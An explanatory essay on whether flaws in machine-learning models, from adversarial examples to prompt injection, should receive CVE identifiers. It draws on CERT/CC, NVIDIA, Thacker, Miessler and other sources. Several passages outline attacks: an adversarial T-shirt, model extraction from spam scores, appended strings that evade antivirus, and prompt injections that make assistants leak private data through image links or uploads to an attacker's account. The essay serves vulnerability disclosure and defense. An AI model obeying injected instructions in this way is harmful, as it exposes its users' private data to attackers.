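Spring and colleagues had trouble identifying the vendor. Under the 2020 rules, if a product's owner considered an issue a vulnerability, everyone else had to accept that. But gradient descent has no owner. The basic version for neural networks dates from the late 1980s, and it has many variants. The closest thing to a vendor was the academics who wrote the original paper, but Spring and colleagues thought the role fit them poorly because it would make them responsible for maintaining an idea. They did not consider this a serious obstacle, since people also identify vulnerabilities in abandoned software.

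Spring and colleagues also needed a security policy that the attack violates, and suggested that the error rates a system's operator is willing to accept could serve as one. Suppose an airport accepts that its baggage scanner will miss one knife in a thousand. An attacker who learns how to disguise knives from the scanner can get all of them through, which exceeds the error rate the airport accepted. The suggestion is plausible, but it makes a violation harder to prove, because a single missed knife is consistent with the policy. Spring and colleagues acknowledged that security analysts find such policies difficult to reason about.

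The 2020 rules also allowed a CNA to count a reported issue as a vulnerability if it had a negative impact. Many networks trained by gradient descent do nothing related to security, but some do, and Spring and colleagues thought an attack on some of them would probably cause real harm. Their case for calling the flaw a vulnerability rested on the error-rate policy, harm in some systems, and the wide discretion CNAs had at the time.

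Under the CVE rules, the number of identifiers depended on whether developers could use the functionality securely. Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use to calculate with decimal fractions, produces small errors that have led to vulnerabilities such as CVE-2006-6499. Programmers know how to handle those errors safely, so each product that mishandles them gets its own identifier. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the rules required one identifier for the algorithm and none for the individual products.

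CVE-2004-2761, the identifier for MD5's weakness, set the precedent for giving an algorithm's flaw a CVE identifier. It covers every program that follows the MD5 specification, whatever code the program uses. The CVE Program treats communication protocols the same way. A flaw in Bluetooth, for example, has the single identifier CVE-2019-9506. Spring and colleagues pointed out that a single identifier makes it clear that the protocol's designers, or the standards body behind it, are responsible for the fix.

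Gradient descent would lack that benefit. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, had published MD5's specification, but an identifier for gradient descent would have pointed to no responsible body, and CERT/CC had no replacement to recommend. The precedent is also old. Spring and colleagues thought that security teams had probably last dealt with an algorithm-level flaw in conventional computing in 2008, when attacks on MD5 became practical.

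The remaining requirements were easy to meet because the flaw was public, it affected systems that customers controlled, and assigning an identifier was within CERT/CC's scope. CNAs were also required to consider only the rules. Spring and colleagues concluded that, by the letter of those rules, the note seemed to deserve a CVE identifier.

### Why some of CERT/CC's analysts disagreed

In a discussion with CERT/CC's analysts, several people in the group thought that the flaw belonged in a catalog of weakness types such as CWE. They repeatedly raised the problem that the flaw had no owner. They also observed that a product may contain a network trained by gradient descent without being exploitable, because an attacker cannot reach every trained model. Many organizations require their staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier within a set time, but the only known response to this flaw was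 to build better defenses around the model.

CWE already had an entry for this kind of weakness, CWE-1039, which covers automated recognition systems that inadequately handle adversarial changes to their input. Spring and colleagues compared this entry with Kumar and colleagues' list of eleven ways attackers can make machine learning fail, and suggested that CWE needed at least ten more entries.

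The analysts' view is persuasive for gradient descent because a single identifier would apply to almost every neural network in use. A security team that received an alert about it would learn only that a product contains a neural network. Spring and colleagues were unsure whether the rules should change or the profession should get used to the result, and they still presented the matter as an open question at a conference in April 2021.

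### What survives under the 2026 rules

The argument that the flaw is a vulnerability is stronger in one respect than it was in 2020, when the CVE Program had no strict definition of a vulnerability. The program has since adopted a definition close to the one CERT/CC was already using. A CNA also can't reject the flaw merely because it concerns machine learning.

Under the rules, CNAs should now assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, which removes one of the analysts' reasons against assigning them. This change doesn't help a customer whose own policy requires a fix within thirty days.

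The counting rule has hardly changed, so the flaw still gets a single identifier if gradient descent has no secure use. If a CNA thinks adversarial training and good surrounding defenses might be enough to make gradient descent secure, it should instead give each vulnerable product its own identifier. That would produce a very large number of identifiers, the opposite of what Spring and colleagues intended.

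Security impact has become a bigger problem because, under the current rules, a vulnerability should have one, and a network that sorts holiday photographs may not. The note covers a whole training method, so its supporters have to argue that a security impact in some systems is enough.

A CVE Record must also name an affected product. Spring and colleagues read the 2020 rules as treating an algorithm as a product whose functionality other products share. The current rules keep the idea of shared functionality, so this reading is still possible, but it seems strained for a mathematical procedure that nobody releases or maintains. A CNA could probably still justify an identifier for gradient descent, though it would be much easier to justify one for something with a publisher and a version number.

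### A trained model and a printed T-shirt

The second experiment used such a product. Xu and colleagues had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, two programs that detect people in images. Both had been trained on COCO, a public collection of labeled pictures. Spring and colleagues imagined a CVE identifier for the flaw and called it "CVE-tee".

Spring and colleagues assigned the identifier to two publicly downloadable models, one for each program. Xu and colleagues had not released their code or specified exactly which model files they used, so Spring and colleagues inferred from the published description that these two were vulnerable. A CNA would want someone to test the actual files before it published a record.

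A trained model is a better candidate for a CVE identifier than an algorithm because it is a software component with a defined version. It can also stay in use for years. YOLOv2, for example, had been available since 2016, long enough for people to build it into products and for a warning to reach them. Spring and colleagues doubted that short-lived models, such as those saved during training, would justify an identifier.

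The advice in a record can also be more specific. For gradient descent, CERT/CC could tell people only to train against attacks and protect the model. For CVE-tee, the operator of a guarded building could require everyone inside to wear a uniform, and have people enforce the rule. The operator could also replace ordinary cameras with infrared ones and use a model trained on infrared images. An attacker would then need clothing that produces a deceptive heat pattern, which is much harder to make than a printed T-shirt. A security manager can estimate what each measure would cost and decide whether it is worth it, though neither fixes the model.

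Whether the T-shirt exposes a vulnerability depends on what the detector is for. A shop that counts its visitors loses very little if one of them goes uncounted, but a warehouse that relies on the same model to detect intruders has a serious problem. Spring and colleagues used an argument of Householder's to explain how an old, well-known behavior can become a vulnerability. Buildings had no vulnerability to airplanes until somebody invented the airplane, and a model's inability to cope with stickers on stop signs became a security matter only with self-driving cars. The dependence on use is a problem for the CVE system, because the publisher of a general-purpose model may not know of any use in which the flaw matters, and may never have promised that the model was fit for security work.

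Copies of a model present another problem. Faster R-CNN was first written in MATLAB. Its authors later released a Python version, and other people rebuilt it for several machine-learning libraries. Spring and colleagues suggested that some of these versions might be similar enough to share an identifier, but expected tracking them all to be difficult. They also left open whether it might be more useful to assign identifiers to the training data or the software that builds the models instead.

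The largest objection is that the same argument applies to every model. As of 2020, an attacker who knew a model's defenses could defeat any of them, so every new model would be released with at least one open CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues thought this was not necessarily bad, since it would warn people to think carefully before using a model where security depends on it. They estimated that models would receive no more than several hundred identifiers a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE identifiers in total in 2019. That is hard to reconcile with their remark elsewhere that numbering models would produce several orders of magnitude more identifiers than numbering algorithms. Presumably they expected reports about well-known models only. A warning that applies equally to every model wouldn't help a buyer choose between them. An identifier for a demonstrated attack with a known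 mitigation, as in CVE-tee, is therefore easier to defend than one for a model's general susceptibility.

### Two early identifiers for learned components

Apple had already assigned an identifier, CVE-2019-8760, to a very similar flaw in Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when it recognizes its owner. According to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019), the flaw affected the iPhone X and later models. A three-dimensional model built to resemble the owner could unlock the phone, and Apple addressed this "by improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple credited Wish Wu of Ant-Financial. According to his speaker biography for the HITB security conference, he got past Face ID with a fake face made of paper.

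Apple (2019) included the identifier CVE-2019-8760 in an e-mailed advisory in September 2019, and the formal record followed on December 18. CIRCL's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019) lists all versions of iOS before iOS 13 as affected, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019) shows that Apple itself assigned the identifier.

The Face ID case avoids most of the difficulties with gradient descent. Apple owns the product and accepted the flaw, the product's security purpose is obvious, and customers could install an updated version. The case also shows that a vendor can respond to a flaw in learned behavior by retraining and announce the result like any other update. Apple published no details of how it changed the models, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the fix was. Spring and colleagues knew of the identifier but chose the T-shirt for their experiment, partly because Apple had disclosed so little and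 partly because they wanted an example that did not depend on a model with a security function. Face ID has such a function, so it is weaker evidence for giving CVE identifiers to flaws in models generally.

The other early identifier, CVE-2019-20634, concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, a spam filter. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the filter put its scores in e-mail headers. An attacker could collect enough scores to train a copy of the filter's model (model extraction), then study the copy to write malicious e-mails that the real filter would score favorably (evasion).

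MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* lists MITRE, not the vendor, as the assigner of the identifier. The older part of the record has "n/a" in the vendor, product and version fields, although the description names the product. The identifier became public on March 30, 2020. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) offered customers mitigations and what the company called "critical clarifications". The company said customers commonly use the filter with a separate scoring service, which suggests that a good score from the filter alone may not get an e-mail delivered. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a copy of the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.7.

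Proofpoint's case is only partly a precedent for model flaws. The attacker exploits what the filter learned about which words make an e-mail look harmless. But the attacker could copy the filter because the product revealed its scores, which was a software design decision. Removing the scores from the headers would presumably block this route without retraining. The same finding might also be harder to get an identifier for today. Under current rules, CNAs should not count "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability merely because an attacker can get around it, and a spam filter is a good example of such detection. A reporter would do better to focus on the exposed scores. The exclusion fits Face ID less easily, because a person who fools it gains access to somebody else's phone.

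CVE identifiers for model flaws have been hard to find. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), the report of an expert workshop, counted only one entry in the National Vulnerability Database about a vulnerability in a machine-learning model as of September 2022, the Proofpoint entry. The count leaves out Face ID, perhaps because Apple's record describes the attack in everyday terms and mentions machine learning only when describing the fix. For researchers to learn about model flaws from CVE Records, the records need to identify the component that failed.

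### What a public number might change

Spring and colleagues valued CVE identifiers mainly as a way for machine-learning researchers and security teams to communicate. Academics had published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014, but Spring and colleagues saw no clear route by which the findings reached the people who run machine-learning systems. The two groups also use some terms differently. Many machine-learning researchers use "threat model" to mean a mathematical assumption about the attacker, such as a limit on how far each pixel may change, while security teams use it to mean a description of what real attackers can do or have done. An attacker who can alter a file can usually alter all of it, so the mathematical limit may have little relevance to a security team.

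An identifier would give security researchers and machine-learning researchers something definite to discuss. But Spring and colleagues expected one for VU#425163 to confuse researchers, because the problem had been public for years and there was no vendor to tell. They claimed only that it "might start some conversations". Security researchers usually give a vendor time to prepare a fix, whereas machine-learning researchers tend to publish attacks without warning anyone. If a paper published that way quickly led to an identifier for a flaw in a widely used product, customers and attackers would learn of the flaw at the same time.

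Two precedents suggest that these customs may change. Spring and colleagues cited medical devices, whose makers gradually built working relationships with security teams, partly because of regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration. Lawfare's *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* notes that programs for receiving vulnerability reports were controversial before private companies widely adopted them. But giving models identifiers could also damage relations. Researchers who see an identifier as a mark against their work may stop sharing their models, particularly if nobody can tell them what to change.

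A second argument is that users need to know about risks that no one has fixed. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, warns that patches for machine-learning flaws are often incomplete and can be expensive or reduce performance, so vendors may be unable or unwilling to apply them. It therefore recommends that disclosures focus more on informing users and emphasize mitigations over patches. A participant in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* similarly said that users who know of inherent vulnerabilities can apply mitigations in time.

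Spring and colleagues thought that the owners of affected systems might discover they had taken on more risk than they realized, and then reconsider their defenses or their need for the system. Security teams already manage some flaws they cannot fix. For example, they commonly restrict SMB, a file-sharing protocol, to a trusted local network. The analysts' concern about mandatory deadlines remains, because a company that must fix every numbered flaw within a month would have to remove the model, grant itself a permanent exception, or change its policy. The case for an identifier is therefore strongest when the record describes a mitigation the customer can apply.

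Supporters also want to stop vendors from dismissing a flaw as normal behavior. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* warns that without established norms for disclosure, organizations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their AI systems and may invest too little in looking for them. CVE-2019-20634 shows that an organization other than the vendor can publish an identifier for a flaw in the vendor's learned component. Spring and colleagues expected vendors to object that an identifier would reveal a trade secret, namely which algorithm a product uses. They thought this objection would carry less weight where the law gives people a strong right to an explanation of automated decisions.

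This argument applies only when there is a vendor, so it doesn't cover an algorithm that nobody owns. It also doesn't always require a CVE identifier. Dempsey and Grotto, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, say that too many organizations are unaware of the vulnerabilities in the AI they adopt, and they want governments to extend existing cybersecurity policies to AI. CSET's recommendations also concern disclosure. Someone can agree with both and still prefer a CERT/CC note, a CWE entry or a separate database. CVE identifiers have the added advantage that companies and government agencies already organize their repairs around them.

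### CERT/CC's position since 2020

CERT/CC has continued to treat AI flaws as part of its ordinary work. In *CVD for AI/ML* (March 2024), Householder proposed adding AI to its guidance on coordinated disclosure and wrote that the new material should build on the 2020 paper. A link later added to the proposal leads to a white paper on what he and his colleagues had learned from coordinating disclosures for AI systems, which he suggested could become part of the guidance.

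The Software Engineering Institute has also set up an AI Security Incident Response Team. Spring and colleagues had suggested such a specialist team for open-source machine learning because ordinary analysts would need new skills to assess the reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how the team and CERT/CC now review reports from FLARE-AI, an open-source platform where anyone can report an AI flaw.

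Lauren McIlvenny, the institute's technical director of threat analysis, gave a more practical reason for this work than the 2020 paper had. People who find a flaw often report it to one vendor without checking whether other products share "the same structural weakness". She said CERT/CC can investigate across vendors and issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes so that toolmakers, the companies that build on their products, and users learn of the problem. She did not say whether an identifier should name the model or the products built on it.

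## The case for numbering only the software around the model

McIlvenny left open whether an identifier should name a model or the products built on it. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and much of the software that runs on them, argues that it should name the products in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a September 2025 post on its developer blog. A weights file has no user accounts and cannot control who may query the model or where the answers go. The framework (the software that loads and runs the model) and the application do those things, so NVIDIA expects developers to make and correct mistakes there.

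NVIDIA sorts the CVE identifiers people have proposed for models into three groups. The first covers bugs in the surrounding software, such as careless handling of user sessions. The second covers tampering before the model reaches the customer, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to supply-chain checks. The third covers statistical behavior common to machine learning, such as bias, memorized training data and susceptibility to adversarial examples. NVIDIA does not count this behavior as a vulnerability and expects application developers to plan for it.

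NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because it publishes models, including the Nemotron family, and would have to deal with any identifiers they received. But it also supplies frameworks, and its proposal does not exempt them. For example, AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists CVE-2025-23249, a flaw in NVIDIA's NeMo Framework. OpenAI (2025) similarly excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its policy on assigning CVE identifiers.

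### Two tests and a comparison with databases

NVIDIA would ask two questions before giving a model a CVE identifier. The first is whether the model failed at its intended job, turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violated a security property. The second is whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

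It supports the function test with a comparison to blind SQL injection. Applications use the language SQL to query databases. If an application pastes a visitor's input directly into a query, the visitor can change the query by typing a fragment of SQL. In the blind version, the attacker never sees the database's contents but can learn them by asking a long series of yes-or-no questions and inferring each answer from how the page behaves. The database works as its makers intended throughout. The fault lies in the application that let strangers write queries, so any identifier should name that application.

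NVIDIA sees the same pattern in most attacks on models.

| Attack | What goes wrong, according to NVIDIA | Where NVIDIA would act |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | The service allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail, such as raw scores | Access control and output handling |
| Leak of training data | The attacker exploits the model's memorization and its confidence about examples it has seen | Query monitoring or differential privacy, applied to the system |
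| Adversarial example or jailbreak | The application fails to detect or limit hostile input | The application |
| Code execution on loading | The file format or framework is insecure | The framework, which should get any identifier |
| Deliberate backdoor | Somebody compromised the model during training | Supply-chain checks, and possibly an identifier for the model |

The conclusion about extraction fits the Proofpoint case, because the National Vulnerability Database places that flaw in the e-mail product that exposed its scores. The conclusion about training data is less convincing. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a result. NVIDIA describes it as a measure for the surrounding system, but developers usually apply it while training the model, so it changes the model's parameters.

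NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate backdoors, because the attacker has altered a particular set of weights, the misbehavior is reproducible, and customers can check whether they have the affected file. Even then, NVIDIA would often prefer to handle the case by verifying where data and files came from. The CVE rules also allow, but don't require, CNAs to treat a maliciously modified product as vulnerable.

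This exception for backdoored models is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's account of a model working as designed, because a backdoored model also applies its parameters exactly as trained. If that were enough to pass the function test, NVIDIA would have to excuse backdoors too. It can make the exception only by comparing the model's behavior with what the developer wanted. By that standard, adversarial examples are also failures, since a developer who trains a model to read road signs wants it to recognize a stop sign with stickers on it. The two cases differ instead on the specificity test, because a backdoor belongs to one set of weights and models derived from it, while adversarial examples affect nearly every model.

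### Naming a bug by what the attacker reaches

Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter who tests AI products, also argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that prompt injection is usually the means of delivering an attack, and that the bug is whatever the application lets the model do once the injection succeeds. He estimates from experience that this is true in around 95% of cases.

His example is an assistant that reads the user's e-mail. A hostile message can make the assistant include an image link in a summary, with private text in the link's address. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server. If the assistant can send e-mail or open web pages, the attacker can also have it mail the summary out or request an address that contains the summary.

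Each of these leaks has its own fix. The application can refuse to load images from unknown sites, ask the user to approve outgoing mail, or open only addresses that the user supplied. Thacker prefers these fixes, which don't require changing the model. He also advises developers to tell the model to ignore instructions in the content it reads, but warns that attackers can usually get around this.

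Thacker's distinction affects how many identifiers a product receives. Someone could block the images and leave outgoing mail open, so the leaks can be fixed independently and would normally count as separate vulnerabilities. But if all three reports have "prompt injection" in the title, the company may reject two as duplicates. Thacker says this has happened to him and his friends and has cost them money, so he has a personal stake. He recommends titles that name the actual bug, such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

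The CVE Program's AI working group may hold a similar view. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the group suggested early on that prompt injections should generally not get identifiers if they only evade detection, but can if they expose personal data or cause other familiar security failures.

### A report that Anthropic first closed as a safety issue

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a data leak in Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Hidden instructions in a document could make Claude collect the user's private data and upload it to an attacker's Anthropic account. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic closed the report because it considered the problem a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

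The flaw, described as a model safety issue, is that Claude follows instructions in text it should only read. Anthropic could train Claude to resist those instructions more often, but it would have no obvious point at which to call the flaw fixed.

The attack also needed a way to send the data out. Claude ran code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access, but the restrictions allowed connections to Anthropic's own file service, so the attacker could receive the data through an account there. If the flaw is described as data exfiltration (the unauthorized transfer of data out of a system), it has an ordinary fix. Anthropic could close that connection or accept uploads only to the session user's own account. Either change would stop this leak even if Claude still followed the document's instructions.

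Anthropic reversed its decision after Rehberger published his findings. In an October 30 update to *Claude Pirate* (2025), a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he writes that Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Anthropic later published an overview of its sandboxes and limits on outgoing connections. The developer Simon Willison notes that the overview includes this leak among the risks the company had missed.

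Finding a fixable cause did not guarantee a prompt fix. The security firm PromptArmor later used the same route in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic had not fixed the flaw Rehberger found.

### Products whose job is to resist deception

"It worked as designed" is a weak answer when customers bought the product to withstand hostile input. In July 2019, the firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. The researchers found that the network relied too heavily on certain strings of text. If an attacker appended those strings to a malicious program, the product would often classify it as harmless.

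CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85% on the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. CERT/CC thought the bypass would take little effort at either rate. It worked because the network had learned to rely on the wrong features. Nobody had broken into the product or found a fault in how it loaded the network.

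The vendor called the bypass a vulnerability. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed that it was universal but described three changes in response. The first added tamper checks to the parser, the code that extracts features from a file. The other two were to the model, one to detect when certain features had too much weight and one to remove the features that were easiest to manipulate. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) then directed users to CERT/CC's note and the vendor's advice, but the note lists no CVE identifier.

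The case appears to pass both of NVIDIA's tests. The model failed at the security job it was sold for, and the strings that defeated it were specific to this product. NVIDIA says only that the answers are no in "almost all cases", so it could accept this case as a second exception, alongside the one it already makes for backdoors.

NVIDIA's defenders can reply that evading antivirus software is not in itself a vulnerability. The CVE rules advise against counting a bypass of inherently imperfect detection, and CERT/CC recently took a similar view of a case that did not involve machine learning. *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026) withdrew CERT/CC's warning about malformed ZIP files that antivirus programs could not read. CERT/CC had learned that standard tools could not open the files either, so an attacker would need a special program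 on the victim's computer to recover the contents. It concluded that the technique hid malicious content but did not meaningfully violate a security boundary. Cisco, whose ClamAV scanner could not read the files, likewise called the finding a suggestion for improvement.

That reply covers only part of the Cylance case. A program with extra strings appended still runs as before, so it needs no special tool on the victim's computer. A CNA could also argue that a filter that misses half or more of modified malware is fundamentally ineffective, which is an exception to the rule on imperfect detection. CNAs could reasonably disagree about that threshold.

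A face lock is a clearer case because anyone who fools it can get into someone else's device. Microsoft assigned an identifier to such a flaw in Windows Hello, the face-recognition sign-in for Windows. The CVE Program's record, *CVE-2025-26644*, classifies the flaw under CWE-1039, the entry on adversarial inputs, and states that an unauthorized attacker could use it for spoofing. Apple had assigned an identifier to a similar flaw in Face ID six years earlier.

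These identifiers are consistent with NVIDIA's position, since each names a product rather than a weights file. Microsoft may also have fixed the flaw outside the model. After an April 2025 update, Windows Hello began to require that a color camera see the user's face. TechRadar's *Microsoft has made it harder to log in to Windows 11* reports that sign-in therefore stopped working in dark rooms, where infrared had previously been enough. heise online's *Windows* cautions that Microsoft has not explicitly linked this problem to the security fix.

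The best version of NVIDIA's argument is therefore that a CVE belongs to the product whose security the vendor promised. Microsoft promised that Windows Hello would keep strangers out, so its customers need to know when Windows Hello fails, whichever component is responsible. This argument works well for face locks and antivirus products, but it gives no reason to exclude a malware classifier that a company publishes only as a weights file, because the model is then the product and the promise is about the model.

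It also concedes that intended behavior can be vulnerable, which the CVE rules already assume. CNAs should normally treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, even though it works as its developer intended. NVIDIA summarizes the CVE definition as harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, leaving out the half about "conditions or behaviors" that allow somebody to violate a security policy. Neither that half nor the catalog of weakness types makes an exception for behavior the developer intended. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a copy of the catalog's entry on prompt injection, describes language models as "designed to treat all instructions as legitimate" and still lists the result as a weakness.

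### A flaw that all models share

NVIDIA's specificity test excludes adversarial examples and most data leaks because any model that an attacker can access without restriction is vulnerable to them. As a definition of a flaw, this test is too narrow, because a weakness shared by every model is still a flaw in each one. CERT/CC, for example, described the Cylance bypass as an instance of a common weakness in machine learning but still published a note about that one product.

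When nobody can use shared functionality securely, the CVE rules call for a single identifier for the flaw, but NVIDIA would assign none. How widely a flaw is shared affects the number of identifiers, but it doesn't determine whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

NVIDIA's stronger argument is that a CVE identifier for a general susceptibility is not useful, because an administrator cannot avoid the susceptibility by replacing one version with another. This is also the objection to assigning an identifier to gradient descent.

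Models differ in how easily an attacker can deceive them, so susceptibility is partly a property of the individual model and not only of machine learning in general. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates its main attack on Claude Haiku and describes Claude Opus 4.5 as more resistant to prompt injection, though PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5 to leak data in a different scenario. A buyer would benefit from knowing how large the difference is, but a CVE Record lists a product as affected or unaffected, and both models would be affected. A measured rate of successful attacks would be more useful to the buyer.

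The specificity test works better for deciding whether a CVE Record would be useful than for deciding whether a flaw exists. Used that way, it would exclude a record stating that a model is open to adversarial examples. It would allow one about the strings that defeated Cylance, because customers could act on that record by checking that they had received the update.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

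Web developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries. The application sends the database a command with placeholders and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as part of the command. It seems fair to blame an application that leaks data through SQL injection, because its developers had a reliable way to prevent it and didn't use it.

Language models have no equivalent of parameterized queries. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a model receives a prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The developer's instructions and a stranger's e-mail go into the same sequence, and the model has no built-in boundary between them. Developers can mark which text is data and train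 the model to prioritize real instructions, but David C thinks these measures may never be as complete as parameterized queries.

NVIDIA says the application has failed if it does not "detect or bound" hostile queries. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. An application developer who cannot reliably detect hostile text has not made the same mistake as a web developer who forgot to use a parameterized query, and this weakens part of NVIDIA's case against the application.

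Daniel Miessler, a security writer and friend of Thacker's, uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, Miessler (2025) points out that security professionals universally call SQL injection a vulnerability rather than a means of delivery. It has its own CWE entry, CWE-89. He thinks prompt injection should, for consistency, get the same label because in both attacks a system mistakes a stranger's text for commands. He acknowledges that prompt injection is worse because it has no equivalent of parameterized queries.

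Miessler also rejects the idea that a risk stops being a vulnerability when an organization has to accept it. The Pope has to walk among crowds, which exposes him to attack. Miessler argues that his security team should still call that exposure a vulnerability, because they may then look for other ways to protect him. Developers who treat a model's confusion of data and instructions as inevitable may stop looking for a design that prevents it.

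Miessler's argument is a good reason to list prompt injection as a type of weakness, but a weaker reason to give a model a CVE identifier. As NVIDIA says, when an application is vulnerable to SQL injection, the identifier is assigned to the application, not the database. Miessler also accepts that a company's bug bounty program may reasonably ask for a demonstrated attack and impact, which is close to what Thacker wants from reporters.

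NVIDIA's best defense of its comparison with SQL injection is that application developers can still limit the damage. David C recommends the same approach because he considers language models "inherently confusable". He compares them to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into misusing them. He advises developers to limit what the system can do by using ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. He also endorses the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under that rule, an assistant summarizing a stranger's e-mail could not send mail on the user's behalf. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the task may not suit a language model. The comparison with SQL injection doesn't explain how to separate data from instructions, but NVIDIA is still right that most of the available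 repairs are in the application.

Limiting privileges does not help when the harm comes from the model's wrong answer. Thacker's example is an AI system that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs may cause it to ignore a real intrusion, and the developer has no dangerous permission to remove. A person could check every alert, but that would defeat the purpose of the system. Thacker accepts that prompt injection is probably a vulnerability in its own right in this case.

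NVIDIA could still insist that the identifier refer to the log-reading product. That would be sensible, since the product's seller chose to rely on the model and customers know the product by name. But if the seller improves the product only by installing a retrained model, customers will in practice be using the version number in the CVE Record to identify which model they have.

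## The case for recording AI flaws in a separate system

A version number in a CVE Record can help customers identify a retrained model only if the flaw has a record, and many model flaws do not. Some researchers want a public record of these flaws but think CVE is the wrong place for it, and they disagree about what it should contain. The narrowest proposal would list types of weakness but not individual products. Broader proposals would cover any harmful behavior of a model, whether or not it affects security. The security researcher Michael Bargury wants people to publish successful prompt injections openly, much as they share malware samples.

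### Recording the type of weakness

CWE already has entries for adversarial inputs (CWE-1039) and prompt injection (CWE-1427). CWE-1427 covers products that use outside data to build prompts for a language model. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a European vulnerability database, a product has this weakness if the way it builds prompts leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from developer directives.

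Suppose a hospital has bought an assistant that answers patients' e-mails. Its security manager can use CWE-1427 to ask the vendor whether a patient's text goes into the same prompt as the developer's instructions. If it does, the hospital can limit what the assistant may read and send. But the entry doesn't record whether anyone has made this assistant leak a medical record, which versions are open to the attack, how serious the leak would be, or whether an update would help. A scanner also can't look up the hospital's version, because a CWE entry doesn't describe particular versions of a product. The vendor's answer would be the same for most assistants built on language models, so the entry is little help in choosing between them.

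CWE-1427 places the fault in how a product builds its prompts, which implies that a careful developer could build them safely. If David C's doubts about marking data and instructions are justified, a developer could follow every suggestion in the entry and still sell a product with the weakness. A weights file builds no prompts, so on a strict reading it does not have the weakness. CWE-1039 comes closer to describing a model flaw because it concerns recognition, which the model itself performs.

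A CWE entry can be used alongside a CVE identifier. By mid-October 2026, 19 CVE Records cited CWE-1427 as the weakness type and supplied the product names and versions that the CWE entry lacks. Listing only the type works best for something like gradient descent, which has no product to name, and some CERT/CC analysts proposed it for that case. For the hospital's assistant, it would omit the product name and version, which the hospital most needs.

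### Reporting flaws that are not security vulnerabilities

A hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men harms people even if nobody attacks it. This bias would not normally qualify for a CVE identifier, because the CVE definition requires a security consequence. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a parallel process for such cases. It defines a flaw as unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and would give accepted flaws their own numbered records, called Common Flaws and Exposures.

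They also think the CVE process suits models badly for practical reasons. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so one wrong answer proves little. If a user reports a single spam message that got past a filter, the vendor can do little more than add it to the training data. A report of a repeatable way to get spam past the filter is much more useful. Many commercial models also run on the vendor's servers with no visible version number, and once the vendor changes the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem.

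Under the proposal, each vendor would publish an extended model card, a document describing what its system is for (its intent) and its limitations (its scope). The intent should include measurable promises where possible. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose vendor promises that it will miss no more than one malicious file in ten for each customer with over 100 computers or other devices. Spring and colleagues suggested a similar error-rate policy for gradient descent, but here the vendor would write the figure down in advance.

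A report would contain:

- details of the vendor, the system and the reporter
- a description of the flaw, including whether it is a one-off or a systematic error
- an explanation of how the behavior contradicts the model card
- sample inputs, with the outputs that the model should not have produced

The vendor first checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether the behavior violates the model card. It may also reject the report on statistical grounds. For example, a detector that misses one malicious file in ten will miss about 100 out of 1,000. If a reporter submits only those 100 files, the detector will seem never to work, even though it performs as its model card states. The reporter can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which can ask the vendor for confidential data that the reporter may not be allowed to see. If the vendor accepts the report, the system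 keeps the samples and tests later versions of the model against them, since retraining can reintroduce an old flaw.

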